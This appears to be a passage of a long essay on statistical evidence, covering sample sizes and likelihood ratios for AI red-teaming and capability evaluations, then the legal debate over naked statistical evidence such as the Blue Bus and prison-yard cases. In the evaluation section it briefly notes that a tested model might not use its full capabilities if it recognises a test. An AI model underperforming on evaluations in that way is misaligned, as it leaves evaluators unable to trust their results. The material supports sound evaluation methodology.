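Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate that, after n failures and no successes, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. After 300 failures, that limit is 3/300, or 1 percent. (The exact figure is 0.99 percent, and 299 trials are just enough to get below 1 percent.) For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the limit after 300 failures rises to about 1.5 percent. Lowering the 95 percent limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures in a row.

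Medicine has used the rule for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies have to apply it when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect. The results can be odd, because the rule's upper limit depends only on how many people took part. A side effect that never happens gets an upper limit of 10 percent after a trial of 30 people, and a harmless AI model would get the same limit after 30 test runs.

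*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much in AI evaluations. If an automatic grader detects only half of a model's successes, 300 trials with no detected success put the upper limit on the model's success rate at 2 percent instead of 1.

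### From one attempt to many

Even if a model succeeds at most once in 100 attempts on average, an attacker who can keep trying may be likely to succeed. With a success rate of exactly 1 percent, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. To be 95 percent confident that an attacker's overall chance is no more than 5 percent, evaluators need about 58 trials with no successes for every attempt the attacker will make, or roughly 5,800 trials for 100 attempts. Repeated attempts matter most when attackers can recognise a success. A hacker can see at once that an exploit works, but a novice with 100 laboratory protocols may not know which one is right.

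Tasks with several steps are harder to analyse, because a failed attempt may or may not erase the attacker's earlier progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2024 evaluation that divided a task into four milestones. The evaluators started two Gemini 1.0 models from a prepared state at each milestone, ten times each, and both models failed every time. Suppose we want to be 97.5 percent confident that a model has at most a 1 in 100 chance of finishing the whole task within a given number of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, each model's 40 failures are enough evidence for at least 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, they are enough for only ten. An attacker who has stolen a password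 still has it when the next step goes wrong, so the smaller figure will often be more realistic.

Splitting a task into milestones greatly reduces the testing needed. The 40 failures put an upper limit of about 1 in 16,600 on the chance of completing all four milestones in one uninterrupted run. Establishing the same limit without milestones would take about 61,000 failed runs of the whole task. *SCARCE* (2026) applies a similar idea to rare failures such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 directly takes about a million samples. If researchers can divide the event into four stages, each with about a 10 percent chance given the one before, they need about 4,000 samples, assuming 1,000 per stage.

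The reduction in testing depends on assumptions that the tests can't check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that earlier attempts never make the model more likely to reach a milestone than it was in the test, and that the model can't reach the goal without passing the milestones. But a model might fail all four milestones because it lacks a single insight, and it would then pass all four once it found that insight. They also cite earlier work in which milestone tests underestimated how often models complete whole tasks.

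### How much should a clean result change someone's mind?

The rule of three gives a confidence limit, and a decision-maker needs a probability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Bandana Kaur, connects the two with a likelihood ratio. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful outputs at an unacceptable rate with a model that gives them at an acceptable rate, which she usually sets at half the unacceptable one. If the two rates are u and s, the likelihood ratio of n clean trials is:

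[(1 − u) / (1 − s)]^n

The smaller the likelihood ratio, the more strongly the clean result indicates that the model is acceptable. To bring the odds of danger down to 1 to L, where L is the cost ratio from Kaplan's rule, the likelihood ratio must be at most 1 / (L × prior odds).

An evaluator who thinks a false clearance is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should clear a model only if the odds of danger are 1/100 or lower. With an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100 and an acceptable rate of 1 in 200, each clean trial multiplies those odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. If the evaluator starts with even odds, it takes 915 clean trials to reach 1/100. The table shows this result and the results for other values.

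| Cost ratio (L) | Prior probability of the unacceptable rate | Clean trials needed if that rate is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 10% | 478 | 4,813 | 48,156 |
| 100 | 50% | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1,372 | 13,806 | 138,145 |

Raising L from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of trials needed by only 50%, whereas making the harmful output ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. Evaluators who disagree about the costs of error may therefore still want tests of similar size, unless they also disagree about how rare a dangerous output could be.

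Most public test sets are much smaller than this. Of the eight that Kaur examined, the largest has 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520. A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 such prompts has a 59 percent chance of giving no harmful responses to 520 of them. Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is even harder. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the rate of harmful responses from 1 percent to half a percent, evaluators need about 3,679 prompts for each model.

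Passing the 915-trial test is very convincing, but almost every acceptable model fails it. A model with the acceptable rate of 1 in 200 would give four or five harmful outputs on average, so it has only about a 1 percent chance of giving none. A more practical test would run roughly 3,250 trials and allow up to 19 harmful outputs. Passing would be about as convincing on average, and an acceptable model would pass about 80 percent of the time.

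This happens because even the acceptable model in Kaur's comparison sometimes gives harmful outputs. At these rates, a single harmful output in 520 trials counts in the model's favour, since the worse model would have given about five. That reasoning suits something like abusive language, where the question is how often it happens, but it makes little sense for a dangerous capability. A single design for a working pathogen would be alarming even if the model produced such designs less often than expected.

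For a capability, the natural alternative is a model that never succeeds. With L = 100 and even odds, the numbers of clean trials needed then fall by half, to 459, 4,603 and 46,050, and a harmless model always passes if the grading is accurate.

Counting harmful outputs also fails to separate a model's capabilities from its tendency to refuse. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuses will produce no harmful outputs, however many harmful prompts evaluators try. That result is evidence about its safeguards. To measure capability, evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or harmless tasks that require the same skills.

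### Why evaluators need a positive control

The large numbers in the table come from tests that even a dangerous model almost always fails. A test that a dangerous model would usually pass needs far fewer trials. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for red-teaming campaigns, in which testers keep adapting to what the model does. The last column shows how many clean runs it takes to reach a likelihood ratio of 1/100.

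| Test | Success rate with a dangerous model | Success rate with a safe model | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 |
| A campaign that separates the two well | 90% | 10% | 3 |
| A campaign that separates them badly | 90% | 85% | 12 |
| A campaign that cannot separate them | 90% | 90% | No number is enough |

Red-teamers often report only their attacks' success rate, which is 90 percent for all three campaigns. But the value of a clean result depends on the gap between the success rate on a model that has the capability and the rate on a safe model. A safe model might appear to succeed because it guesses the right answer to a multiple-choice question, or because a grader mistakes confident nonsense for a working recipe.

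To find out how often a dangerous model would succeed, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the capability. They test it with the same prompts, tools and time limits as the new model. If the control also fails, the test can't detect the capability, and the new model's failure is very weak evidence that the capability is absent. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report their scores.

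The control also needs enough runs. If it succeeds in ten out of ten, evaluators can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its true success rate is at least 74 percent. Assuming an incapable model never succeeds, the new model would then have to fail four runs out of four to reach a likelihood ratio of 1/100. Two failures out of two would be enough if evaluators knew the control's success rate was 90 percent.

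A control far above the capability threshold may pass a test that a model just above the threshold would fail, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is. The best control is therefore only slightly more capable than the threshold requires. The comparison also assumes that the new model uses its capabilities as fully as the control does, which may be untrue if the new model can recognise a test.

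Evaluators can get stronger evidence that a capability is absent by testing something easier than the dangerous task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, includes a sample paragraph in which a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 percent on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. Science undergraduates score 60 percent, and answering such questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60 percent or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to further tests.

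Suppose that 98 percent of models with the skill would score at least 60 percent on an easy test, as would half of the models without it. A score below 60 percent is then 25 times as probable from a model that lacks the skill as from one that has it. A score of 60 percent or more is only about twice as probable from a model that has the skill. Failing is therefore more informative than passing, unlike in the server example. But this approach only works while models still fail the easy test, and Anthropic's models had passed most of its quick biology tests by early 2026.

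### Prompts that repeat one another

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but the prompts in a test set rarely are. Evaluators often write a few templates and produce many variations of each. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little information.

The usual correction is the *design effect*. If each template has m variations and the correlation between their results is ρ (0 for unrelated results, 1 for identical ones), the design effect is:

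1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent prompts they are equivalent to. Suppose a test has 300 prompts, made from 12 templates with 25 variations each, and the correlation is only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit after a clean result rises from 1 percent to about 3.4 percent. If the correlation were 1, the 300 prompts would be equivalent to only 12, and the limit would be 22 percent.

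Clustering weakens a clean result more than it weakens an average score. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a design effect of 1.5 makes the confidence interval around a score about 22.5 percent wider, because the width grows with the square root of the design effect. The limit from the rule of three grows with the design effect itself, so the same design effect would raise it by 50 percent.

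For average scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. This method doesn't work when the model fails every question, because the scores don't vary and so can't be used to estimate how correlated the answers are. Evaluators could estimate this correlation from the positive control, which does produce successes, or, more cautiously, count all prompts from the same template as one trial. Writing 300 different prompts avoids the problem.

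Sampling several answers to the same prompt has a similar effect. Kaur describes Anthropic's disclosure that 4 of 328 prompts had led Claude 2 to produce a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters for deployment because users receive responses.

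The most extreme case is an expert who sends a model 100 messages, basing each one on the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial. If the expert never elicits the capability, the upper limit on the success rate is 95 percent, which is almost no limit, rather than the 3 percent that 100 independent trials would give. A second trial requires another expert to start again without knowing what the first one tried.

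### Many capabilities and repeated tests

A developer may want to rule out 20 dangerous capabilities at once. If it clears a model only when all 20 tests are clean, the decision needs no correction for multiple testing, as explained in the previous section. But if it publishes 20 upper limits, each at 95 percent confidence, at least one of them may well be too low.

To be 95 percent confident in all 20 limits together, evaluators can apply the Bonferroni correction and use 99.75 percent confidence for each. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes about 6, and showing that a rate is below 1 in 100 takes 597 clean trials per capability instead of 299. For 1,000 capabilities, the 3 would become only about 10. The correction remains practical because the number of trials per capability grows logarithmically with the number of capabilities.

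False alarms are a bigger problem. Twenty tests of 597 trials produce 11,940 answers, and a grader that wrongly flags 1 answer in 1,000 would flag about 12 of them even if the model were harmless. A rule that allowed no flagged answers would then fail nearly every model. Evaluators can fix this by repeating each apparent success and having a person check it. If only 1 percent of false alarms would survive that check, Kaur calculates that a success that does survive raises the odds that the model has the capability 100-fold.

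Repeating a whole test until the model records no successes is much less defensible. A model with a success rate of 1 in 100 has about a 5 percent chance of failing every trial in a 299-trial test. If its developer runs the test 14 times with new prompts, the model is more likely than not to fail every trial in at least one run. Evaluators can prevent this practice by registering the test in advance and reporting every run. If the developer has retrained the model between runs, evaluators should also use prompts that the model has never seen.

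### Stopping when the results look good

Evaluators often look at results as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear. With an ordinary significance test, this raises the chance of a false positive. Five evenly spaced looks at the data raise it from 5 percent to about 14 percent. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no effect. When the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, a dangerous model will therefore pass eventually if evaluators keep checking.

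Statisticians have developed methods that stay valid however often people look at the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical practice, explains them as bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and a bettor is unlikely to win a lot, so large winnings are strong evidence that it is false.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model succeeds at least 1 time in 100. The evaluators could bet as follows:

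1. They start with 1 unit of imaginary money.
2. After each failure, they multiply it by 0.995/0.99, a gain of about half a percent.
3. After each success, they halve it.
4. They stop and reject the null hypothesis if they ever have 20 units.

If the null hypothesis is true, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluators can therefore check after every trial and keep the error rate at 5 percent. A run with no successes reaches 20 units after 595 trials, and each success means they need about 138 more failures.

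The evaluators could also bet everything on the model never succeeding. They would then have 20 units after 299 clean trials, the number the rule of three requires, but a single success would leave them with nothing. The more cautious bet takes about twice as many trials, but they can see a few successes without losing everything. Their total under that bet is the reciprocal of Kaur's likelihood ratio, and it reaches 100 units after 915 clean trials.

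Zhou and colleagues use this approach for audits in which the auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers. In one experiment, they simulated a system that did badly on advanced chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where to look could show the problem in 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often missed it and passed the system, a result that was misleading about the system even though it correctly described their audit.

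They also proved that there is no comparable shortcut to passing an audit. An auditor can stop as soon as one question exposes a failure, but if the auditor has planned, say, 200 questions, no valid method can reliably declare a pass before all 200 are finished, because the next question might expose a failure.

### Failures nobody has thought of

Every test described so far looks for a particular capability or kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. The paper's method also uses bets, so a developer can keep testing and stop as soon as the upper limit on that chance is low enough.

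They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent, they needed 3,045 sessions on average. New kinds of failure kept turning up, so they needed far more than the roughly 30 trials that the rule of three requires when none turn up. When an AI judge did most of the labelling, only 896 sessions needed accurate labels, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943 to make up for the judge's mistakes.

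The method treats all failures alike, whether an agent deletes a file or helps to start an epidemic. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. Even if the damage were limited to a million deaths per success, 30,000 trials without a success would still leave an upper limit of 100 expected deaths per attempt.

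## Why is purely statistical evidence distrusted in court?

Kaplan's rule treats a standard of proof as a probability. Under this rule, a court should rule against a defendant whenever the evidence makes the claim probable enough, whatever kind of evidence it is. But courts often refuse to do so when the only evidence is a figure about a group, such as the share of a town's buses that one company runs, even if the figure is high enough. Lawyers call such a figure *naked statistical evidence*. It shows that the claim is usually true in cases of that kind, but adds nothing specific to the case being decided. Test scores are statistics too, so the reasons for the refusal may also matter for AI models.

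### Three cases

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a hypothetical rodeo in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). The organisers count 1,000 people in the seats but have collected only 499 admission fees. They issued no tickets, so nobody can show who paid and who climbed the fence. They sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1 percent, which satisfies the preponderance standard. Cohen thought it would be plainly unjust to make him pay. By the same reasoning, the organisers could sue everyone in the stands, win every case and collect 1,000 fees, including 499 from people who had already paid.

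The Blue Bus case is based on a real accident. At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving through Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". Rapid Transit was the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street, and according to its timetable one of its buses should have been there at about that time. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled that the case should not go to a jury, because a private or chartered bus could also have used the street. The court conceded that the "mathematical chances" might somewhat favour Smith's claim, but held that a preponderance of the evidence required "actual belief" in it.

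Nobody had given the court any percentages, but Tribe (1971) added one in *Trial by Mathematics*. In his version of the case, a blue bus hits someone, and the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. An 80% probability would satisfy even the clear and convincing standard, as most judges understand it.

Nesson (1979), in *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, moved the problem to a criminal trial. Twenty-five identically dressed prisoners are in a yard with a guard, who trips and knocks himself out. A distant witness sees one prisoner walk away and hide in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. The man in the shed then mixes with the rest, and nobody can tell which one he was. Any prisoner charged has a 96 percent probability of guilt, higher than the 90 percent that judges usually give for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Nesson argued that a court still may not convict,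 because the criminal standard rules out an "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood" to one person's guilt.

Most people who hear about cases based on purely statistical evidence think the defendant should win, yet they would accept other evidence that is no more reliable. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares evidence that a company owns 70 percent of the buses with testimony from an eyewitness who is right about buses 70 percent of the time. Courts readily accept the testimony, although about 30 of every 100 buses she attributed to the company would belong to someone else.

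The discomfort remains even at higher probabilities. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Martin Smith imagines that 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and only one has paid. Joe is one of the 100, so he is 99 percent likely to be a thief. Smith thinks it would be wrong to convict him, and wrong even to tell his family and employer that he is a thief.

### How jurors react

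In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether jurors reason this way. He asked people to judge a lawsuit over an accident with a bus that could have belonged to either of two companies. Some read that the Blue Bus Company ran 80 percent of the buses on the road. Others read that a witness, whose identifications were right 80 percent of the time, had identified the bus as the company's. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, summarise the result: people put the probability at about 80 percent in both versions but were much more likely to find against the company when the evidence came from the witness. They understood and believed the traffic figure but were less willing to base a verdict on it. Wells tested experienced trial judges as well as students, so it is hard to dismiss the reaction as inexperience.

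Wells also compared two kinds of expert testimony about tyre tracks. One expert said the tracks matched 80 percent of the Blue Bus Company's vehicles and 20 percent of its rival's. A second expert concluded from the tracks that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, using a method that was right 80 percent of the time. People were much more willing to rely on the second expert. Wells suggested that they want evidence whose truth depends on what happened. If the bus belonged to the rival, the second expert's conclusion was false, but the first expert's statement about how many vehicles match the tracks would still be true.

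That is a finding about psychology, and jurors could be making a systematic error. Whether courts should also be reluctant to rely on purely statistical evidence is a separate question.

### Trial by mathematics

Lawyers have given courts reasons to be wary of numbers. After a robbery in Los Angeles in 1964, witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail, and a neighbour saw her get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted the description. At the trial, the prosecutor had a mathematics instructor assume a probability for each of six features, from 1 in 3 for the blonde hair to 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Multiplying them gave 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted the couple.

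The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Tribe, who had drafted much of the opinion as a law clerk, explains the mistakes in his article. No data supported the six probabilities. Multiplying them makes sense only if the features are independent, but men with beards often have moustaches. The calculation also left out the chance that the witnesses were wrong or the robbers were in disguise. Most importantly, the prosecutor presented 1 in 12 million, the supposed chance that a random couple would fit the description, as the chance that a couple who did fit were innocent. If there were 24 million couples in the area, two would fit on average, and either one would be about as likely to be innocent as guilty.

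The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls this confusion the *prosecutor's fallacy*. Judge Rakoff made the same mistake about p-values in the ephedra case.

Better arithmetic would fix most of this, but Tribe thought jurors might still give too much weight to whichever part of the case has a number, because they can't put a number on the chance that a witness is lying. He also thought the Massachusetts judges would have been wrong to ask Betty Smith for a higher percentage, at least if the aim was to minimize mistakes. He thought their ruling made sense as a requirement that she either offer some individual proof of whose bus it was or explain why she had none.

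### The evidence nobody brought

On that reading, the market share is inadequate because better evidence was probably available. Betty Smith might have questioned the company's drivers, or found out whether anyone had chartered a bus that night. David Kaye argued that the absence of such evidence changes the probability itself. Suppose the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses. If its bus did the damage, there is an 80 percent chance that the victim could find specific evidence of this, such as a driver's log. If another bus did it, there is a 10 percent chance that she would find evidence wrongly pointing to the company. If she presents only the market share, the probability that the bus was the company's falls from 80 to 47 percent, and she should lose under the ordinary preponderance standard.

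Purely statistical evidence lacks what the economist John Maynard Keynes called *weight*. *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) distinguishes the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence, which is how much relevant evidence there is, for or against the claim. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. A coin that nobody has tossed and a coin that has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 may both have a 50 percent chance of landing heads next time, but the second figure rests on far more evidence.

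Cohen built his theory of legal proof on a similar idea, that a claim becomes better proved as the court rules out ways it could be false. A lawyer who cross-examines an eyewitness about the light, her eyesight and any grudge against the company is testing for possible errors, and the case gets stronger with each one ruled out. The rodeo organisers have not ruled out any of the ways their claim could be wrong. Cohen concluded that degrees of legal proof don't follow the ordinary mathematics of probability.

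Weight explains much of the distrust in real lawsuits, where a party that offers only a percentage has often not looked very hard for other evidence. It also fits a rule that Tribe describes for accidents of unknown cause. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and carelessness causes more than 60 percent of such falls, a court can reasonably treat carelessness as proved unless the owner, who is better placed to know what happened, offers another explanation.

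But weight does not explain why most people wouldn't convict in the prison yard case, where there is no more evidence to find. If weight means the share of the obtainable evidence that the court has seen, the court has seen all of it. If weight means the amount of evidence, courts would also have to reject a case that rested on one honest witness to an event that left no other trace.

In "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson instead attributed the defect to the lack of a causal connection. She argued that evidence against a particular defendant must be connected, in an appropriate way, with the fact it is meant to prove. When a witness sees a blue bus and later testifies to its color, the bus is a cause of the testimony. The accident did not cause the company's market share, and a court that relied on the market share would be right only by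 luck. The same applies to the numbers in the rodeo and yard examples.

A lot depends on which causal connections count as "appropriate". Jealousy can be evidence of a murder even though it comes before it, so the evidence must be allowed to be a cause of the crime as well as an effect. But then the size of a company's fleet would also qualify, because it helps to cause the company's buses to be on a given street at a given time. Martin Smith points out that a court with no reason to doubt a witness would be right to accept her testimony even if she had invented it and no bus had caused it.

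### Would the evidence have been different?

Enoch and colleagues start with an example in which you hold one of a million lottery tickets and the draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You can be almost certain that you lost, but most people would say that you don't *know* it. If you check the winning numbers in a newspaper, you do know, even if misprints make the chance of error the same. The difference is that the newspaper would probably have printed your number if you had won, whereas the odds would have looked the same either way.

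Philosophers call a belief *sensitive* if you probably would not have held it had it been false. The eyewitness makes a court's belief about the bus sensitive, because she probably would not have named the company if the bus had belonged to someone else. A court relying on market share would have reached the same verdict even then, because the market share would have been the same.

Enoch and colleagues deny that their explanation justifies anything. They ask whether you would want your children to have a legal system whose courts convict only when they know that someone is guilty, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and they call a preference for the first a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

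They distrust statistics because of incentives instead, adapting an argument from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98 percent of the crowd has sneaked in and the court convicts on that figure alone, a ticket won't protect him, so he may as well sneak in too. If half the crowd has paid and the court relies on a camera that tells payers from gatecrashers correctly 90 percent of the time, 10 percent of its convictions would be mistaken, compared with 2 percent for the crowd figure. But buying a ticket would cut John's chance of conviction from 90 to 10 percent. The camera would therefore discourage gatecrashing more, even though its convictions are less accurate. Kaplow wanted standards of proof to take this sort of effect into account.

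The argument applies to the other cases too. A prisoner who expects a court to convict everyone in the yard has less reason to stay out of the attack. And if courts always blame the biggest bus company, its small rivals can drive carelessly without being held liable.

The incentive explanation has gaps, as Enoch and colleagues admit. Courts accept evidence of motive, even though a motive also exists before anyone decides to commit a crime. Some crimes would not happen at all if the defendant stayed at home, so the statistics could not then count against him. Where incentives don't matter much, or other considerations outweigh them, Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to treat good statistics worse than a witness.

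Martin Smith objects to using sensitivity as the test. If the witness had a private grudge and would have blamed the company whatever she saw, her testimony is insensitive, even if the bus was the company's. But a court that doesn't know about the grudge may properly rely on it. Statistical evidence can also be sensitive. If Joe took his television on impulse, and would otherwise have gone home without one, the evidence that he was carrying a television wouldn't exist if he were innocent. It would still be wrong to convict him on that evidence. A court also can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether Joe is guilty.

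These objections are strong against using sensitivity to judge a particular verdict. They are weaker against the argument about incentives, because that argument is about general rules. A rule that lets courts rely on apparently honest witnesses gives people a reason to behave well even if some witnesses lie.

The legal scholar Michael Pardo has proposed that the relevant property is *safety*. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. The court's belief that a particular spectator climbed the fence could easily have been false, since 499 people just like him had paid. Enoch and Spectre reply in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) that they doubt the legal value of safety too, and remain sceptical about letting such concepts determine legal policy.

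### Mistakes that need explaining

Martin Smith's proposal starts with whether a mistaken verdict would need an explanation. If an eyewitness says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company and she is wrong, something must explain the error, such as a lie, a false memory or another company copying the logo. If the court instead relied on the company's 90 percent market share, the error needs no explanation, because the bus was just one of the 10 percent run by other companies.

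He says that evidence gives *normic support* to a claim if it would take more explaining for the claim to be false than for it to be true. He proposes that courts should find someone guilty or liable only when the evidence as a whole gives this support. This requirement is separate from probability, so a criminal court might demand both normic support and a probability of 90 percent.

This test handles the standard cases well. One of the 25 prisoners was in the shed, and it could just as well have been the defendant. The lying witness is not a counterexample, because her lie is the kind of explanation that a false accusation would need. A court can also apply the test without knowing who is guilty, which it can't always do with sensitivity.

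A claim can have normic support without being very probable. Psychologists have found many causes of eyewitness error, such as poor light, stress and leading questions. An error from any of these causes has an explanation, but together they may make it quite likely that a witness is mistaken. Martin Smith takes this as a reason to keep a probability threshold as well. He also concedes that he has not shown why the law should care about normic support. It may not matter much to someone wrongly convicted of murder that the court's mistake has an explanation. Enoch and colleagues, by contrast, do give a reason for caring about sensitivity.

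Unlike Enoch and colleagues, the philosopher Sarah Moss gives knowledge a central role. She argues that to convict, jurors must know that the defendant is guilty, which requires ruling out every relevant alternative. In the yard example, the obvious alternative is that the defendant was the man in the shed, and jurors can't rule that out using the 96 percent figure. She extends this to civil cases by allowing knowledge of probabilities. A court must *know* that the bus was probably the company's, and market share may not be enough for that, because the court should keep in mind that this bus could be an exception.

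Moss's account explains why the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court wanted "actual belief", but it needs a way to decide which alternatives are relevant. Any witness might be lying, but courts ignore this possibility unless something suggests it. The account must explain why they can't also ignore the possibility that the bus was an exception to the statistics. Saying that statistics make exceptions relevant and testimony doesn't comes close to restating the puzzle. Knowledge also requires truth, so a court that convicts an innocent person on convincing forged evidence didn't know that he was guilty, though it may have done nothing wrong.

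### Fairness to the one who didn't do it

Other explanations focus on the risk to an innocent defendant. If a court convicts all 25 prisoners, only 4 percent of its verdicts are wrong, but the innocent man in the shed is certain to be convicted. If the court relied instead on a witness who could tell attackers from bystanders 90 percent of the time, his risk of conviction would be 10 percent. In the terms used earlier for test results, being in the yard has a likelihood ratio of 1 among these prisoners because all of them were there, so the 96 percent probability of guilt is entirely a prior.

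The philosopher David Wasserman argued that such verdicts also fail to respect people's autonomy, because they treat a man's conduct as determined by what the people around him did, even though he was free to act differently, as the man in the shed did. This objection is stronger for prisoners than for a bus company, because the company's market share results from its own actions.

Statistical evidence also depends on the choice of *reference class*, the group from which a statistic comes. Customs officers at New York's Kennedy Airport arrested Charles Shonubi in 1991 with 427 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried on all eight. Judge Jack Weinstein estimated the missing amount from the records of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. The appeals court rejected the estimate because it wanted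 evidence specific to Shonubi. The philosopher Mark Colyvan and two colleagues used the case to ask whether it was a crime to belong to a reference class. Shonubi was also a toll collector, and an estimate based on toll collectors who smuggled heroin would presumably have been different.

Enoch and colleagues think it is a mistake to object that statistical evidence punishes people for belonging to a reference class. A court that relies on statistics still punishes people for the crime, just as a court that relies on fingerprints doesn't punish them for their fingerprints. People are also entitled to a reasonably accurate procedure, and good statistics make procedures more accurate. Choosing the right group is still difficult, but the same problem arises with witnesses. For example, a witness who identifies buses correctly 70 percent of the time may do much worse at one in the morning.

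### The case for using the statistics

Refusing to use statistics can lead to more wrong decisions. In 100 accidents like Tribe's, a court that always held the company with 80 percent of the buses liable would be wrong 20 times, while a court that never did would be wrong 80 times, each time leaving an injured person without compensation.

*Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that statistics alone should be enough for a civil ruling or even a criminal conviction. The philosopher David Papineau reaches a similar view in *The Disvalue of Knowledge*. He calls the concept of knowledge a relic of a bygone age and argues that courts do harm by caring about it instead of just asking how probable guilt is.

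Perhaps statistical evidence differs from other evidence only in that its risk of error is explicit. In *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Shaviro notes that the prison yard evidence carries a stated 4 percent risk of error, while nobody calculates the risk of convicting on an eyewitness's word. He doubts that this difference can support a strong moral distinction, but he finds the intuition that it does persistent enough to deserve a closer look.

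The legal scholar Mike Redmayne reviewed the proposed solutions in 2008 and doubted them. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan, who defend a probabilistic view of legal proof, are wary of relying on such artificial cases. Someone who hears about the rodeo may quietly doubt that the count was right, or that nobody saw the defendant at the gate, and either doubt would lower the probability from 50.1 percent to below half. This is a good reply for the rodeo but a weaker one for Joe's case, because the doubts would have to be large to bring 99 percent down to a level at which nobody would convict.

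Courts are less consistent than the puzzle suggests. In 1980 a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks. Martin Smith doesn't count this evidence as purely statistical, because a Hertz logo on somebody else's truck would need an explanation. In 1970 the U.S. Supreme Court let juries infer that a defendant's heroin was illegally imported, unless he explained otherwise, because about 98 percent of the heroin in the country was. Nesson objected that if the 98 percent figure was not proof by itself, the defendant's silence was supplying the rest of the proof, and the Constitution doesn't allow prosecutors to use silence as evidence.

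Civil courts sometimes have a better option than all-or-nothing liability. The drug DES, which many women took during pregnancy, harmed some of their daughters. Decades later, the daughters often couldn't find out which company had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from manufacturers according to market share, so that each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused overall. At Cohen's rodeo, the same method would mean charging each of the 1,000 spectators 50.1 percent of the entrance fee. The organisers would collect exactly the 501 fees they were owed, but spectators who had already paid would end up paying about one and a half times the fee. Few people would want a criminal court to use this method and give each of the 25 prisoners 96 percent of a sentence.

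### DNA matches

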